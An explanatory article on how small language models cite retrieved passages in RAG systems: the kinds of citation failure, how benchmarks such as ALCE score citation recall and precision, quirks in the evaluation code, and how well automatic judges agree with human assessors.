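# How reliably small language models cite their sources, and how this is measured

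## What is a citation in a retrieval-based answer, and how can it fail?

A language model is a program that writes text one small piece (a token) at a time, using patterns learned from a very large body of writing. Many systems that answer questions with such a model first search a collection of documents. They add the passages they find to the model's input along with the question, and instruct the model to answer from those passages and show which passage supports each statement. A citation marker, usually a number in square brackets such as [2], identifies the supporting passage so that a reader who doubts the answer can open it and check.

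That check fails if the marker is missing, leads to a passage about something else, or has a number that matches no passage. Even when the check succeeds, the citation can mislead the reader about where the answer came from.

### From question to marked answer

*Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (Lewis, Perez and colleagues, 2020) describes a system that joins a retriever, which searches for text, to a generator, which writes it. The researchers called this combination retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. They cut a copy of Wikipedia into 21 million passages of 100 words each and used a neural network to turn each passage into a vector (a list of numbers). A second network does the same to the question. To score a passage, the retriever multiplies its vector and the question's vector entry by entry and adds up the products. It returns the passages with the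 highest scores. The generator then writes an answer from the question and a retrieved passage joined end to end.

In the version that uses one passage for a whole answer, the probability of an answer y to a question x is

p(y | x) ≈ Σ p(z | x) · p(y | x, z)

where the sum runs over the top-ranked passages z. The first factor is the retriever's weight for a passage, and the second is the generator's probability for the answer given that passage. The sum blends the passages, and the finished text carries no trace of which one supplied what. Plain RAG, in other words, does not cite. Schreieder, Schopf and Färber (2025), in *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation*, their survey of 134 papers, point out that a designer has to add a mechanism for it.

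Most current systems skip the sum and put all the retrieved passages into one prompt, the text that the model receives. *Citation Failure* (Buchmann and Gurevych, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks when a coup took place in the capital of the DR Congo. A web search returns several passages, and the system numbers them. Passage [2] contains the fact that Kinshasa is the capital, and passage [4] is a report of a coup in Kinshasa on 28 March 2004. The answer needs both, because [4] alone does not identify Kinshasa as the capital.

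The prompts in their experiments begin with an explanation of the task and three worked examples. The passages follow, each preceded by its number in square brackets, and the question comes last. For questions that need several passages, the model is told to give a short answer using only the supplied text, followed by the numbers of all the passages a reader needs to verify it. An example of a good output is "28 March 2004 [2] [4]".

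The model generates those brackets as ordinary text, just as it generates the date, and nothing in ordinary generation ties the digit 2 to the second passage. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (van Dort and Heuss, 2026) reduces citing to a single step after the answer, where the next token is either an opening bracket or a full stop, so the choice of one token can be enough to omit a citation.

Numbers in the text are the most common citation style, according to Schreieder and colleagues. Some systems print a separate list of references, quote the evidence word for word, or colour the words that a source influenced. The cited unit ranges from a whole document to a single token.

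### Memory, supplied text and small models

An answer can draw on both the model's parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and a searchable collection of passages. Lewis and colleagues call these the model's parametric and non-parametric memory. Anyone can read a passage in the collection or replace it when the facts change, but nobody can look up a fact, such as a date, by reading the parameters.

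On the Kinshasa question, the model's memory and the retrieved passages overlap. The name of the Congolese capital probably appears many times in most models' training data, so a model may need only passage [4] to produce the date, but the reader may still need [2]. Buchmann and Gurevych therefore require a model to cite the relevant passages even when it already has the information in memory. They treat citations as corroborative, meaning that a citation identifies text according to which the statement is true. They distinguish this from contributive attribution, which estimates how much each part of the input affected the output.

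How much a model can hold in memory depends on its size, but there is no agreed size below which a model counts as small. *Collaborative Language Models for Semantic IoT Data Processing* (2026) puts the published upper limits at roughly 5 to 10 billion parameters. *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* (2025) defines a small model as one that fits on a common consumer device and responds fast enough to serve one user, which in 2025 included most models under 10 billion parameters. *Less Is More* (2026) puts the limit for phones at about 3 billion. About 8 billion is a reasonable working limit because it includes the widely used 7- and 8-billion-parameter models that run on one modest graphics card.

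People run such models to avoid the costs and delays of a remote service, or because they have no remote service they can use. *Even Small Reasoners Should Quote Their Sources* (Langlais, Chizhov and colleagues, 2025) mentions places without broadband and workplaces whose secured systems are hard to combine with an outside provider. Privacy is the other usual reason, though it is weaker than it sounds. *Sub-Billion, Super-Frontier* (2026) cautions that logs, telemetry and a badly secured disk can expose data that never left the building.

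Retrieval suits small models because their memory is poor. Langlais and colleagues note that recall improves with the number of parameters, and they designed their own small models to work from an external store of sources. But a cited answer must also follow a format, because a citation marker is a small piece of structured output. *Less Is More* lists errors that small models make when producing structured output, such as translating field names into another language or stopping in the middle of a token.

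### Three ways to obtain the markers

The Kinshasa output above comes from a model that writes the answer and its citation markers together. *Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation* (Saxena, Padia and colleagues, 2025) calls this generation-time citation. The model chooses each marker based on the text so far and the passages in the prompt, and does not go back to revise it. A single pass takes little compute, which matters on a phone. But the citations then depend on how well the model follows the requested format, which *C²-Cite* (2026) identifies as the weak point of the approach.

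A designer can use software to prevent some citation errors instead of relying on the model to avoid them. Yeginbergen, Wührl and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Evidence Grounding via Structured Inline Citation Generation*, test constrained decoding, in which a rule-based program tracks whether the model is writing a claim, a document identifier or a quotation, and blocks any next token that would break the format or depart from the document's wording. If the model gets stuck, it starts again, up to three times, with more randomness each time. If the prompt contains five passages, such a rule prevents the model from citing [9], but the model can still cite [3] when the supporting evidence is in [2]. Anthropic's *Citations*, the documentation for a feature of its Claude models, contains a similarly limited guarantee that every citation points to a document the user supplied.

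Alternatively, the system can choose the evidence before it writes the answer. *Attribute First, then Generate* (Slobodkin, Hirsch and colleagues, 2024) divides the work into three steps. The model first copies out the relevant stretches of text, here the clause about the capital from [2] and the report of the coup from [4]. It then sorts these into groups, one for each planned sentence, and writes each sentence from its group and the sentences already written. The group serves as the citation, so there is no separate marker to omit. However, the model can still add a detail from memory when it writes, and Buchmann and Gurevych object to how long the repeated model calls take.

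Citations can also be added after the answer is written. A first pass drafts the answer without markers, and a second pass checks the whole draft against the evidence and adds them. The second pass may be a search program or another model, and it doesn't need any information about the first. IBM Research publishes add-on weights for its Granite models of 2 and 8 billion parameters that only add citations, and they work on answers by any model. The method can fail in the Kinshasa case. The draft "28 March 2004" matches the wording of [4] but shares no words with the fact in [2], so a program that searches with the answer alone is unlikely to return that passage. It has to search with the question as well.

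Real products mix these approaches. Cohere says its Command R, a larger model, first predicts which documents are relevant and then which of them it will cite. The model then writes the answer and finally inserts the citations.

### How the Kinshasa answer can go wrong

Suppose that the search returned five passages. The table lists what can then go wrong.

| Output | What is wrong | Kind of failure |
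|---|---|---|
| 28 March 2004 | There is no marker | Omitted citation |
| 28 March 2004 [4] | Nothing identifies Kinshasa as the capital | Incomplete evidence |
| 28 March 2004 [3] [4] | [3] stands where [2] should | Wrong passage |
| 28 March 2004 [2] [9] | There is no passage [9] | Fabricated reference |
| 1960 [2] [4] | No passage supports the answer | Response failure |
| 28 March 2004 [2] [4] | The model took the date from memory | Post-rationalised citation |

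The row with "1960" is what Buchmann and Gurevych call a response failure, because no combination of the supplied passages supports the answer. Its two markers are the right ones for the question, but no choice of markers could support that answer. The first four rows are what they call citation failures, in which the answer is valid but the cited passages together do not provide complete evidence for it. The distinction matters when scoring citations, because a system that gives wrong answers needs different repairs from one that gives right answers with bad markers.

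A true statement can still be a response failure. For example, renegade members of the presidential guard attempted another coup in Kinshasa on 11 June 2004. If a model answered with that date, the answer would count as a response failure unless one of the other passages covered the event.

An output can also have too many markers. In "28 March 2004 [2] [3] [4]", the cited passages together fully support the date, so this is not a citation failure by this definition, but one of the markers points to a passage that does not help.

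The answer in the last row of the table looks exactly like a perfect one. In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) use the term post-rationalisation for when a model answers from parametric memory and then finds a passage that agrees, perhaps only because it contains the same words. They set three conditions for a faithful citation: the document is among those retrieved, it supports the statement, and it had a causal effect on the statement. The citation to [9] fails the first condition and the citation to [3] fails the second. A post-rationalised citation to [4] can meet both and fail only the third, which a reader cannot check by comparing the answer with the passage.

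### A missing citation and a false one

A reader who gets the answer "28 March 2004" with no citation marker can see that it is missing. According to Buchmann and Gurevych, the reader must then either spend time searching for more sources or discard an answer that was in fact good.

A false citation makes an answer such as "1960 [2] [4]" look checked, and a reader in a hurry will assume it was. A reader who opens the passages will catch this error in seconds, because they clearly give a different date. Spotting a mismatch in a medical or legal text may take expert knowledge. Van Dort and Heuss worry most about people who depend on AI for information and cannot judge the underlying documents, since a decorative citation gives them a false sense of security.

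Wallat and colleagues consider fabricated references relatively easy to spot. When passages are numbered, a one-line program can check whether a cited number, such as [9], is in the list. An invented paper with a plausible title and authors takes longer to detect. A citation to a real but wrong passage is worse than either, because only reading the passage reveals the error.

People can reasonably disagree about whether a post-rationalised citation is harmful. A reader who only wants to confirm the date gets what they need, even if the model answered from memory. But the citation may also lead the reader to believe that the system works from its documents, and so to trust it later when its memory is wrong.

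Omitting the marker is sometimes correct. The prompt that van Dort and Heuss use tells the model to answer from its own knowledge, without a citation, when the document is irrelevant. Under that instruction, if the model answers "28 March 2004" with no marker, the reader cannot tell whether the date came from memory or from passage [4] with the marker left out.

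## How is citation accuracy scored?

Most citation scores in use today derive from one benchmark, ALCE (Automatic LLMs' Citation Evaluation). Gao, Yen and colleagues introduced it in *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations* (2023) because human raters are expensive and their judgements are hard for other groups to reproduce. ALCE has 1,000 questions from each of three existing datasets. ASQA has ambiguous factual questions that need several short answers, QAMPARI has questions answered by a list, and ELI5 has "how" and "why" questions from a Reddit forum. The system being tested searches a collection of 100-word passages, writes an answer and cites passages by number in square brackets.

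ALCE scores fluency and correctness as well as citations, because citation scores are easy to inflate. Gao and colleagues tested this on ASQA by copying the top search result word for word as the answer and citing it as the source. These answers had citation scores of 99.4 out of 100, but their fluency score was 20.8, against 66.6 for ChatGPT. Copying only the first two sentences fixed the low fluency and kept the citation scores at 98.7. However, the copied sentences contained only 18.9% of the expected short answers, against 40.4% for ChatGPT.

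### Recall and precision in ALCE

ALCE treats each sentence of an answer as one statement (for QAMPARI, each item in the list) and allows at most three citations per statement. To decide whether passages support a statement, it uses TRUE, an 11-billion-parameter entailment model, which predicts whether one text follows from another. Any errors TRUE makes directly affect the scores.

Let s be a statement, C the set of passages it cites, and φ(text, s) the output of the entailment model, which is 1 if s follows from the text and 0 if not. Then:

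- The citation recall of s is 1 if C is not empty and φ(all of C joined together, s) = 1. Otherwise it is 0.
- A citation c is irrelevant if (a) φ(c, s) = 0 and (b) φ(C without c, s) = 1. In words, c does not support the statement alone, and the other passages support it without c.
- The citation precision of c is 1 if s has a recall of 1 and c is not irrelevant. Otherwise it is 0.

An answer's recall is the average score of its statements, and its precision is the average score of its citations. The benchmark score is the average across answers.

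Because of condition (a), a model doesn't lose precision by citing three passages that each state the same fact. Gao and colleagues chose this because human writers also cite redundant sources, and readers may welcome several for a critical claim such as medical advice. Because of condition (b), a model also doesn't lose precision by citing passages that support a statement only together, such as [2] and [4] in the Kinshasa example.

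Requiring s to have a recall of 1 prevents unrelated citations from earning full precision. Suppose a sentence cites two passages that have nothing to do with it. If either is removed, the other still doesn't support the sentence, so condition (b) is not met and neither passage counts as irrelevant. Without the recall requirement, both would earn full precision.

The requirement also makes the score strict. The answer "28 March 2004 [4]" doesn't cite the passage that identifies Kinshasa as the capital, so its recall is 0. The citation to [4] then also gets a precision of 0, even though [4] is one of the two correct passages.

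### A worked example

Suppose that a system supplies five passages and the model writes five sentences.

| Sentence | Cites | Situation | Recall | Precise citations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S1 | [1] | [1] supports it | 1 | 1 of 1 |
| S2 | [2] [4] | They support it only together | 1 | 2 of 2 |
| S3 | [2] [3] | [2] is enough and [3] is irrelevant | 1 | 1 of 2 |
| S4 | [7] | There is no passage [7] | 0 | 0 of 1 |
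| S5 | none | There is no marker | 0 | – |

In S2, neither passage supports the sentence alone, but removing either one leaves it unsupported, so both citations are precise. In S3, passage [3] does not support the sentence and [2] supports it without [3], so [3] meets both conditions for irrelevance. Recall is 3/5. If the invented marker counts as a wrong citation, precision is 4/6.

### Passage numbers that do not exist

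The definitions assume that every citation points to a passage in the collection, so they do not cover an invented number such as [7], and its treatment depends on the code. The code released with *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations* does the scoring in *eval.py*. A university laboratory's adaptation of that file, *run_eli5_eval.py*, first compares the citation numbers in each sentence with the number of supplied passages. If any number is too high, the program gives the sentence a recall of 0 and does not add its citations to the total. The same lines appear in *evaluator.py*, from a later citation toolkit, so they very probably come from the original *eval.py*.

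This rule removes [7] from the denominator, so precision is 4/5 instead of 4/6. Recall stays at 3/5. If S4 had cited [5], a real passage on another subject, precision would have been 4/6, so the program gives a higher score for inventing a source than for choosing the wrong one.

An invented citation number does more damage to the scores when it appears next to a good citation. If S1 cited [1] [7], the sentence would get a recall of 0 even though [1] supports it, and both citations would drop out of the precision count. If S1 cited [1] [3], its recall would still be 1. Measuring how often a model fabricates references requires a separate count of out-of-range numbers, because neither score isolates them.

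Other conventions in the code can also change a score:

- *run_eli5_eval.py* recognises only the first number after an opening bracket, so it treats "[2, 4]" as [2]. In that format, S2 would lose its support.
- The number [0] passes the range check. The program subtracts 1 from every number to find the passage, and in the programming language Python, position −1 is the last item in a list. A citation to [0] therefore counts as a citation to the last passage.
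- The program discards everything after the first line break, so a model that puts each point on a new line has only its first point scored.

*evaluator.py* contains two routines that score the example differently. One counts [7] as a wrong citation and gives a precision of 4/6, but it omits the requirement that the sentence has a recall of 1, so it has the loophole described above. The other follows the ALCE rule for invented numbers, but by default it scores only the first three sentences of an answer, so it would ignore S4 and S5 and give the example a recall of 3/3. Two papers can therefore both report "ALCE citation recall" but score the same answer differently.

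### What happens when bad markers disappear

Deleting [3] from S3 and [7] from S4 leaves four citations, all of them precise, so precision rises to 4/4. Recall does not change, because S1, S2 and S3 are still supported and S4 and S5 are still unsupported.

The deletion helps the reader a little, because no marker now leads to the wrong place. But two of the five sentences are still unsupported, and precision doesn't measure that. A model that cites only once in a long answer has perfect precision if that citation is correct. This matters for small models, which often omit citations. Gao and colleagues similarly prioritize recall because high recall goes with a well-supported answer, while precision mainly saves the reader from checking superfluous passages.

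Much later work combines the two scores. *Learning Fine-Grained Grounded Citations for Attributed Large Language Models* (2024) uses their harmonic mean, called citation F1:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

| Version of the example | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| [7] counts as a wrong citation | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| [7] drops out, as in *run_eli5_eval.py* | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.69 |
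| After deleting [3] and [7] | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.75 |

F1 rises from 0.63 to 0.75 although no more sentences are supported. Systems with nearly the same F1 can also differ in recall and precision. In an experiment in *A Library of LLM Intrinsics for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025), Llama 3.1 70B answered the ALCE questions with citations. The researchers then removed the citations and had an 8-billion-parameter Granite model, with add-on weights for citing, supply new ones. F1 was 59.7 for the large model and 59.8 for the small one, but the large model had a recall of 61.4 and a precision of 58.1, while the small one had 54.8 and 65.9. A reader of the small model's citations would find more statements without full support but fewer useless passages.

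F1 also depends on when the averaging happens. Some evaluations compute F1 for each answer and then average the scores, while others average precision and recall first and compute F1 from those averages. If one answer has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.5, and another has these figures reversed, the first method gives an F1 of 0.67 and the second gives 0.75.

### Does precision punish extra citations too much?

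Suppose a statement combines two facts, and a model cites three passages for it. Passages [2] and [5] both contain the first fact, and [4] contains the second. ALCE labels [2] and [5] irrelevant because neither supports the whole statement alone, and the statement is still supported if either one is removed. Precision is therefore 1/3, even though every cited passage contains evidence. Removing both "irrelevant" passages would also leave one of the facts without support.

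Gao and colleagues acknowledge this flaw. They describe a rule used by Nelson Liu and colleagues, whose human judges could rate a passage as supporting a statement fully, partially or not at all. Under this rule, a partially supporting passage counts as precise if the cited passages together fully support the statement and none does so alone. All three citations in the example would then count. But Gao and colleagues knew of no model that could recognise partial support, and ChatGPT did poorly when they tried it.

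*On the Capacity of Citation Generation by Large Language Models* (2024) proposes a repair that needs only yes-or-no judgements. A citation is relevant if it supports the statement alone, or if it completes the support when added to some of the other cited passages that are not sufficient without it. Passage [2] completes [4], and so does [5], so precision in the example rises from 1/3 to 3/3. In the five-sentence answer, [3] remains irrelevant, because [2] is already sufficient for S3. (The condition that the other passages must be insufficient is in the paper's text but missing from its printed formula. A programmer who followed the formula literally would count any passage cited next to a sufficient one as relevant.)

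The paper scores the same outputs with both sets of definitions. These are the precision figures for its models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, after worked examples in the prompt and a second pass to refine the citations:

| Model | ALCE precision | Revised precision |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 61.6 | 70.3 |
| Mistral 7B | 60.7 | 74.8 |
| Llama 3 8B | 55.4 | 76.9 |
| GLM-4 9B | 61.2 | 72.6 |
| Qwen2 7B | 60.7 | 70.2 |

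Llama 3 8B moves from last place to first, and the larger GPT-3.5 rises from 39.5 to 72.3. The paper also revises the definition of recall, but this has a smaller effect, adding 1 to 5 points for the five models in the table. A low ALCE precision can therefore mean that a model cites useless passages or that it cites several passages with overlapping evidence. The revised precision rule is fairer to models that cite overlapping evidence, but most published results use the original.

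### Scores for when the right evidence is known

Some datasets list the passages that contain the evidence for each question. A program can then score citations by comparing two lists, with no entailment model. If G is the set of right passages and C the set of cited ones,

citation precision = |C ∩ G| / |C|

citation recall = |C ∩ G| / |G|

where |C ∩ G| is the number of passages in both sets. Penzkofer and Baumann, in *Evaluating and Fine-Tuning Retrieval-Augmented Language Models to Generate Text With Accurate Citations*, use scores of this kind. They give the model one to three relevant documents, three random ones and three that resemble the question but do not answer it. They also score a baseline that cites one to three documents at random, which gets an F1 of 0.16. That gives a floor against which to judge a weak model.

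Recall and precision against known evidence differ from the ALCE scores of the same names. ALCE recall is a share of statements, while recall against known evidence is a share of passages. For example, "28 March 2004 [4]" scores 0 for both recall and precision in ALCE, but against the known evidence, [2] and [4], it has a recall of 1/2 and a precision of 1.

Comparing lists doesn't check the answer itself, so "1960 [2] [4]" gets a perfect citation score even though no passage supports the date. The method also depends on a complete list, because citing a passage that supports the answer just as well but is missing from the list counts as an error.

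Buchmann and Gurevych leave wrong answers out of the score. They start from recall at k, the share of the right passages found among the first k citations. They set k to one more than the number of right passages, so a model cannot score well by citing everything. The Kinshasa question has two right passages, [2] and [4], so k is 3. The citations [2] [3] [4] get a recall of 1, while [1] [3] [5] [2] [4] get 0 because both right passages come after the third citation. Filtered recall is the average recall at k over only the questions that the model answered correctly. A short free-text answer counts as correct if it scores above 0.7 for word overlap with the reference answer, and a yes-or-no or multiple-choice answer must match exactly.

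Suppose a model answers four questions that each need two passages. It answers two correctly, citing both needed passages for one and only one for the other. It answers two incorrectly, citing one needed passage for one and none for the other. Recall at k averages over all four questions, giving (1 + 0.5 + 0.5 + 0) / 4 = 0.5. Filtered recall averages over only the two answered correctly, giving (1 + 0.5) / 2 = 0.75. The gap shows how much of the apparent citation problem comes from wrong answers.

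The filter makes models harder to compare, though, because each is scored on a different set of questions. A weak model may answer only the easiest questions correctly, or hardly any. Qwen3-0.6B had a filtered recall of 50.0 on a set of multi-step questions, but it answered only 1.1% of them correctly, or about 27 of 2,417.

### Separating the search from the model

A model cannot properly cite a document that the search never found. Chaganti (2026), in *On-Device Deep Research at 4B*, separates the two sources of loss for a 4-billion-parameter model that writes research briefs on a laptop. With R as the set of documents that the search returned,

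retrieval recall = |R ∩ G| / |G|

utilisation = |C ∩ G| / |R ∩ G|

citation recall = retrieval recall × utilisation

The last line holds because |R ∩ G| cancels. Retrieval recall is the share of the right documents that the search found, and utilisation is the share of those that the model cited.

For example, suppose ten documents contain the evidence for a brief and the search finds five of them. The model cites four of those five, plus two others that are not among the ten. Retrieval recall is 0.5, utilisation is 0.8 and citation recall is 0.4. Citing all five would have raised citation recall only to 0.5, so the low score is mostly due to the search missing the other five.

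Chaganti also measures faithfulness, the share of cited claims that follow from the source they cite, whether or not that source is on the list. If the brief has 20 cited claims and 12 of them follow from their sources, faithfulness is 0.6. Multiplying it by citation recall gives what Chaganti calls trustworthy coverage:

trustworthy coverage = faithfulness × citation recall = 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24

Faithfulness alone would give too high a score to a model that supports its claims well from the wrong documents, and citation recall alone would do the same for one that lists the right documents without using them properly. However, trustworthy coverage does not guarantee that any single claim both cites a right document and follows from it. For example, a brief might contain two cited claims when there is only one right document. One claim follows from its source, but that source is the wrong document.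 The other cites the right document but does not follow from it. Faithfulness is 0.5, citation recall is 1 and trustworthy coverage is 0.5, even though neither claim meets both conditions.

Published coverage scores may also differ slightly from the product of average faithfulness and average citation recall. In one of Chaganti's runs, those averages were 0.581 and 0.396, which multiply to 0.230, but the reported coverage is 0.222. This is probably because the two scores are multiplied for each brief before the results are averaged.

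Faithfulness covers only claims with a citation, so a model can raise it by citing only its safest claims. Chaganti therefore also reports the uncited-claim rate, which is the share of all sentences that have no citation. In the five-sentence example the rate is 1/5, because S4 counts as cited even though its marker doesn't point to any passage. The rate directly measures omitted citations and requires neither an entailment model nor a list of correct passages. It was above one half in every one of Chaganti's runs.

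### The size of the cited unit

All of these scores depend on what counts as one citable unit. ALCE uses 100-word passages because people can check them easily and more of them fit into a prompt. Other benchmarks number every sentence. In *Are Finer Citations Always Better?*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested how much this choice matters. They gave complete documents to four models with 8 to 120 billion parameters. Each document was divided into numbered chunks of 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32 sentences, and only the numbering changed, not the text. A separate language model, Qwen3-Next-80B, judged the citations. Precision was the share of cited chunks that contained anything relevant, and recall was 0, 0.5 or 1, depending on how fully the cited text as a whole supported the statement.

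A model that cites two eight-sentence chunks has cited far more text than one that cites two sentences. To keep the comparison fair, Wang and colleagues compared only statements that cited similar amounts of text. For Llama-3.1-8B, the smallest model, they found these gains in F1:

| Sentences cited per statement | Finest chunk compared | Best chunk | Gain in F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4–7 | 1 sentence | 4 sentences | 22.4% |
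| 8–15 | 1 sentence | 4 sentences | 66.7% |
| 16–31 | 2 sentences | 8 sentences | 2.2% |
| 32–63 | 4 sentences | 16 sentences | 41.8% |

Across all statements, moving from one-sentence to eight-sentence chunks raised the model's F1 by 27.8% and lowered its answer accuracy by 2.3%. The best chunk size also varied with the task. F1 was 0.472 with one-sentence chunks on all four datasets and 0.617 with the best size for each dataset, chosen in hindsight. When the researchers chose the sizes on half of the questions and tested them on the other half, F1 was 0.579, a better estimate of what a designer could achieve.

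The gains in the table follow no clear pattern, and with only four datasets the individual percentages are uncertain. The direction of the effect is more reliable, because the best chunk size was larger than the smallest available in all 16 combinations of model and amount of cited text.

Part of the gain may come from how precision is calculated. Suppose a model cites sentences 5 to 8 of a document, and only sentence 6 supports the statement. With one-sentence chunks, one citation in four is relevant, so precision is 0.25 and F1 is 0.4. If the same four sentences form a single chunk, precision and F1 are both 1, even though the reader has the same text to check.

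Wang and colleagues respond to this objection by noting that recall does not depend on how the cited text is divided, yet it also peaked below the largest chunk size in 15 of the 16 combinations. This is good evidence that very large chunks harm citation, but it does not show how much of the improvement from one sentence to four is real and how much comes from the way citations are scored. Wang and colleagues suggest that models find the right region of a document but not the exact sentence, which would make single sentences an unnatural target.

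Chunk size can change which model ranks higher. For statements citing 16 to 31 sentences, Llama-3.1-8B had an F1 of 0.536 with two-sentence chunks, compared with 0.398 for Llama-3.3-70B and 0.393 for GPT-OSS-120B. With four-sentence chunks, both larger models scored higher than Llama-3.1-8B.

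## How reliable are the automatic judges of citations?

Unless the right passages are known in advance, a citation score depends on a program that judges whether a passage supports a statement. In ALCE, a single wrong rejection lowers both recall and precision. Researchers use entailment models, small purpose-built checkers and large general models as judges. These judges' verdicts differ from human verdicts, and from one another, often enough to change the results.

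### How a judge reaches a verdict

TRUE, the entailment model in ALCE, takes a passage and a statement and outputs "1" for supported or "0" for unsupported. Its score is the probability it assigns to "1", and a threshold turns that score into a verdict. A score of 0.62 counts as supported at the usual threshold of 0.5 but as unsupported at a threshold of 0.7.

*MiniCheck* (2024) describes a much smaller checker, with 770 million parameters, that works in the same way but learned from harder examples. GPT-4 wrote these examples by taking a fact from a claim, writing two sentences that support the fact only in combination, and including both in a document. It then wrote another version of the document without one of the sentences. Only the complete document supports the claim, so the checker has to learn to look for every part of the evidence. HHEM, from the company Vectara, is another small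 classifier that scores a pair of texts between 0 and 1.

Long documents have to be split because these models were built for short inputs. In the *MiniCheck* experiments, TRUE read 350-token chunks and the new checker read 500-word chunks. Such a checker scores the statement against each chunk and keeps the highest score. This works if one chunk contains all the evidence. If a web page names Kinshasa as the capital in its introduction and reports the coup 1,000 words later, no chunk contains both facts, and the checker will probably reject a statement that combines them, even though the page supports it. ALCE mostly avoids the problem because three 100-word passages fit into one input.

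A large language model used as a judge receives the statement, the passage and written instructions, and returns a label. It can usually process a whole page at once. It returns no probability to compare with a threshold, so the wording of the instructions determines how strict it is.

*MiniCheck* compared all three approaches on ten datasets that people had labelled. The measure was balanced accuracy, which averages the share of supported claims that a judge accepts and the share of unsupported claims that it rejects, so guessing scores 50. TRUE scored 61.0, the *MiniCheck* model 74.7 and GPT-4 75.3. Checking about 13,000 claims cost $0.24 with the small model and $107 with GPT-4. Newer large models have since overtaken GPT-4, but many citation scores still come from TRUE, which did only modestly better than guessing. (The short chunks, which the researchers chose to suit their hardware,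 may have cost it some accuracy.)

### Thresholds and partial support

Raising the threshold makes a judge accept fewer unsupported statements and reject more supported ones. For most checkers the exact value matters little, because their scores are nearly always close to 0 or 1. *MiniCheck* reports that tuning the threshold separately for each dataset raised its own model's balanced accuracy by only 0.4 points and TRUE's by 1.9. But SummaC-CV, an older checker, rose from 62.1 to 71.3. For such a model, 0.5 is an arbitrary cut-off, and two research groups using different thresholds would report different support rates for the same answers.

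A similar question arises with large models when a passage supports only part of a statement. The *MiniCheck* benchmark counts partial support as no support. The Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), a series of evaluations organised by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), gives partial support half a point.

The choice can matter more than the choice of judge. Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues (2025), in *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track*, published the labels that NIST's assessors and GPT-4o gave to the same 6,742 pairs of a sentence and a cited passage. These are the support rates that follow from them:

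| Partial support counts as | NIST assessors | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| No support | 40.8% | 46.1% |
| Half | 53.1% | 64.1% |
| Full support | 65.3% | 82.0% |

GPT-4o chose "partial support" for 36% of the pairs, and the assessors chose it for 25%. The assessors chose "no support" much more often than GPT-4o did. The gap between them is therefore 5 points under the strictest rule and 17 points under the most generous.

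### How often judges agree with people

The TREC comparison covered 45 systems and 36 questions. The assessors and GPT-4o checked each sentence against only the first passage it cited, so for the Kinshasa answer with [2] [4], they would have seen only [2]. On 22 of the questions, the assessors did not see GPT-4o's labels, and they agreed with it on 56% of the sentence-passage pairs. Some of that agreement is due to chance, which Cohen's kappa corrects for. A kappa of 0 means the agreement expected by chance and 1 means perfect agreement, and the published figures give a kappa of about 0.33.

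On the other 14 questions, the assessors saw GPT-4o's label before choosing their own, and agreement rose to 72%. The higher agreement is weak evidence that the judge is accurate, because a person who sees a plausible label may accept it without checking.

Both GPT-4o and the human assessors made mistakes on the disputed pairs. Thakur and colleagues had another person re-judge 537 of these pairs without help. On the pairs from the 22 questions, this person agreed with GPT-4o 51% of the time and with the original assessor 31%. The assessors had sometimes missed a supporting sentence in the middle of a passage, or accepted a statement that the passage didn't contain, perhaps because they knew it to be true. GPT-4o tended to overlook details at the end of a sentence, and it sometimes gave partial credit to a passage that only shared the sentence's theme. One extra reader can't settle which side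 is more accurate overall, but the result shows that a single human label is an unreliable standard.

GPT-4o and the assessors agreed more on the ranking of whole systems than on individual verdicts. Kendall's tau, which measures how closely two rankings match, was above 0.79. Ignoring ties, this means they put at least 89% of pairs of systems in the same order. The remaining pairs are likely to be systems with similar scores, which are often the ones a researcher cares about comparing.

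*Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (Leung, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) tested newer judges on harder material. It used a method from *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) that extracts each claim and its link from a report and retrieves the linked page. The test document was a single long report on 25 topics. The researchers had altered about 60% of its claims, for example by changing a date or swapping cause and effect. For each of the report's 624 pairs of a claim and a source, a judge decided whether the source was relevant and whether it supported the claim, a total of 1,248 decisions per judge. To establish the correct labels, six language models proposed answers, and a human reviewer checked them all and settled the 378 decisions on which the models disagreed.

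F1 measures how well the citations that a judge accepts match those marked as acceptable in the reviewed labels. On relevance, F1 ranged from 0.700 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 0.908 for the much cheaper GPT-5-mini. On factual support, it ranged only from 0.649 to 0.750, and the differences were within the margin of error. Price did not predict accuracy, although the most expensive judge cost 49 times as much as the cheapest.

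The table compares two judges that had similar F1 scores but opposite tendencies when assessing factual support. The paper's text doesn't give the false-accept rates and support rates, but they can be calculated from its other figures.

| | GPT-5.4-mini | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|
| F1 | 0.671 | 0.649 |
| Supported claims rejected | 18% | 47% |
| Unsupported claims accepted | 14% | 2% |
| Support rate reported (correct rate: 18%) | 26% | 12% |

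For the same document, a researcher using GPT-5.4-mini as the judge would report more than twice as much support as one using GPT-OSS-120B. The strictness of GPT-OSS-120B matters in practice because TREC used it as the automatic judge of support in 2025, according to *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* (Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues, 2026). But these rates come from one report full of planted errors, and GPT-OSS-120B may behave differently on TREC's short passages.

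### Which errors judges miss

Automatic judges are less accurate when the evidence is spread over several passages. In *Can LLMs Evaluate Complex Attribution in QA?*, Hu, Chen and colleagues (2024) built a test set of about 24,000 items from a database of linked facts. They knew which facts led to each answer, so they could delete or replace one and know how the correct label would change. A judge had to label the evidence as supportive, partially supportive, contradictory or irrelevant. Given a few worked examples, GPT-4 chose the correct label for 74.5% of the items that needed a single citation and 49.2% of those that needed a chain of facts.

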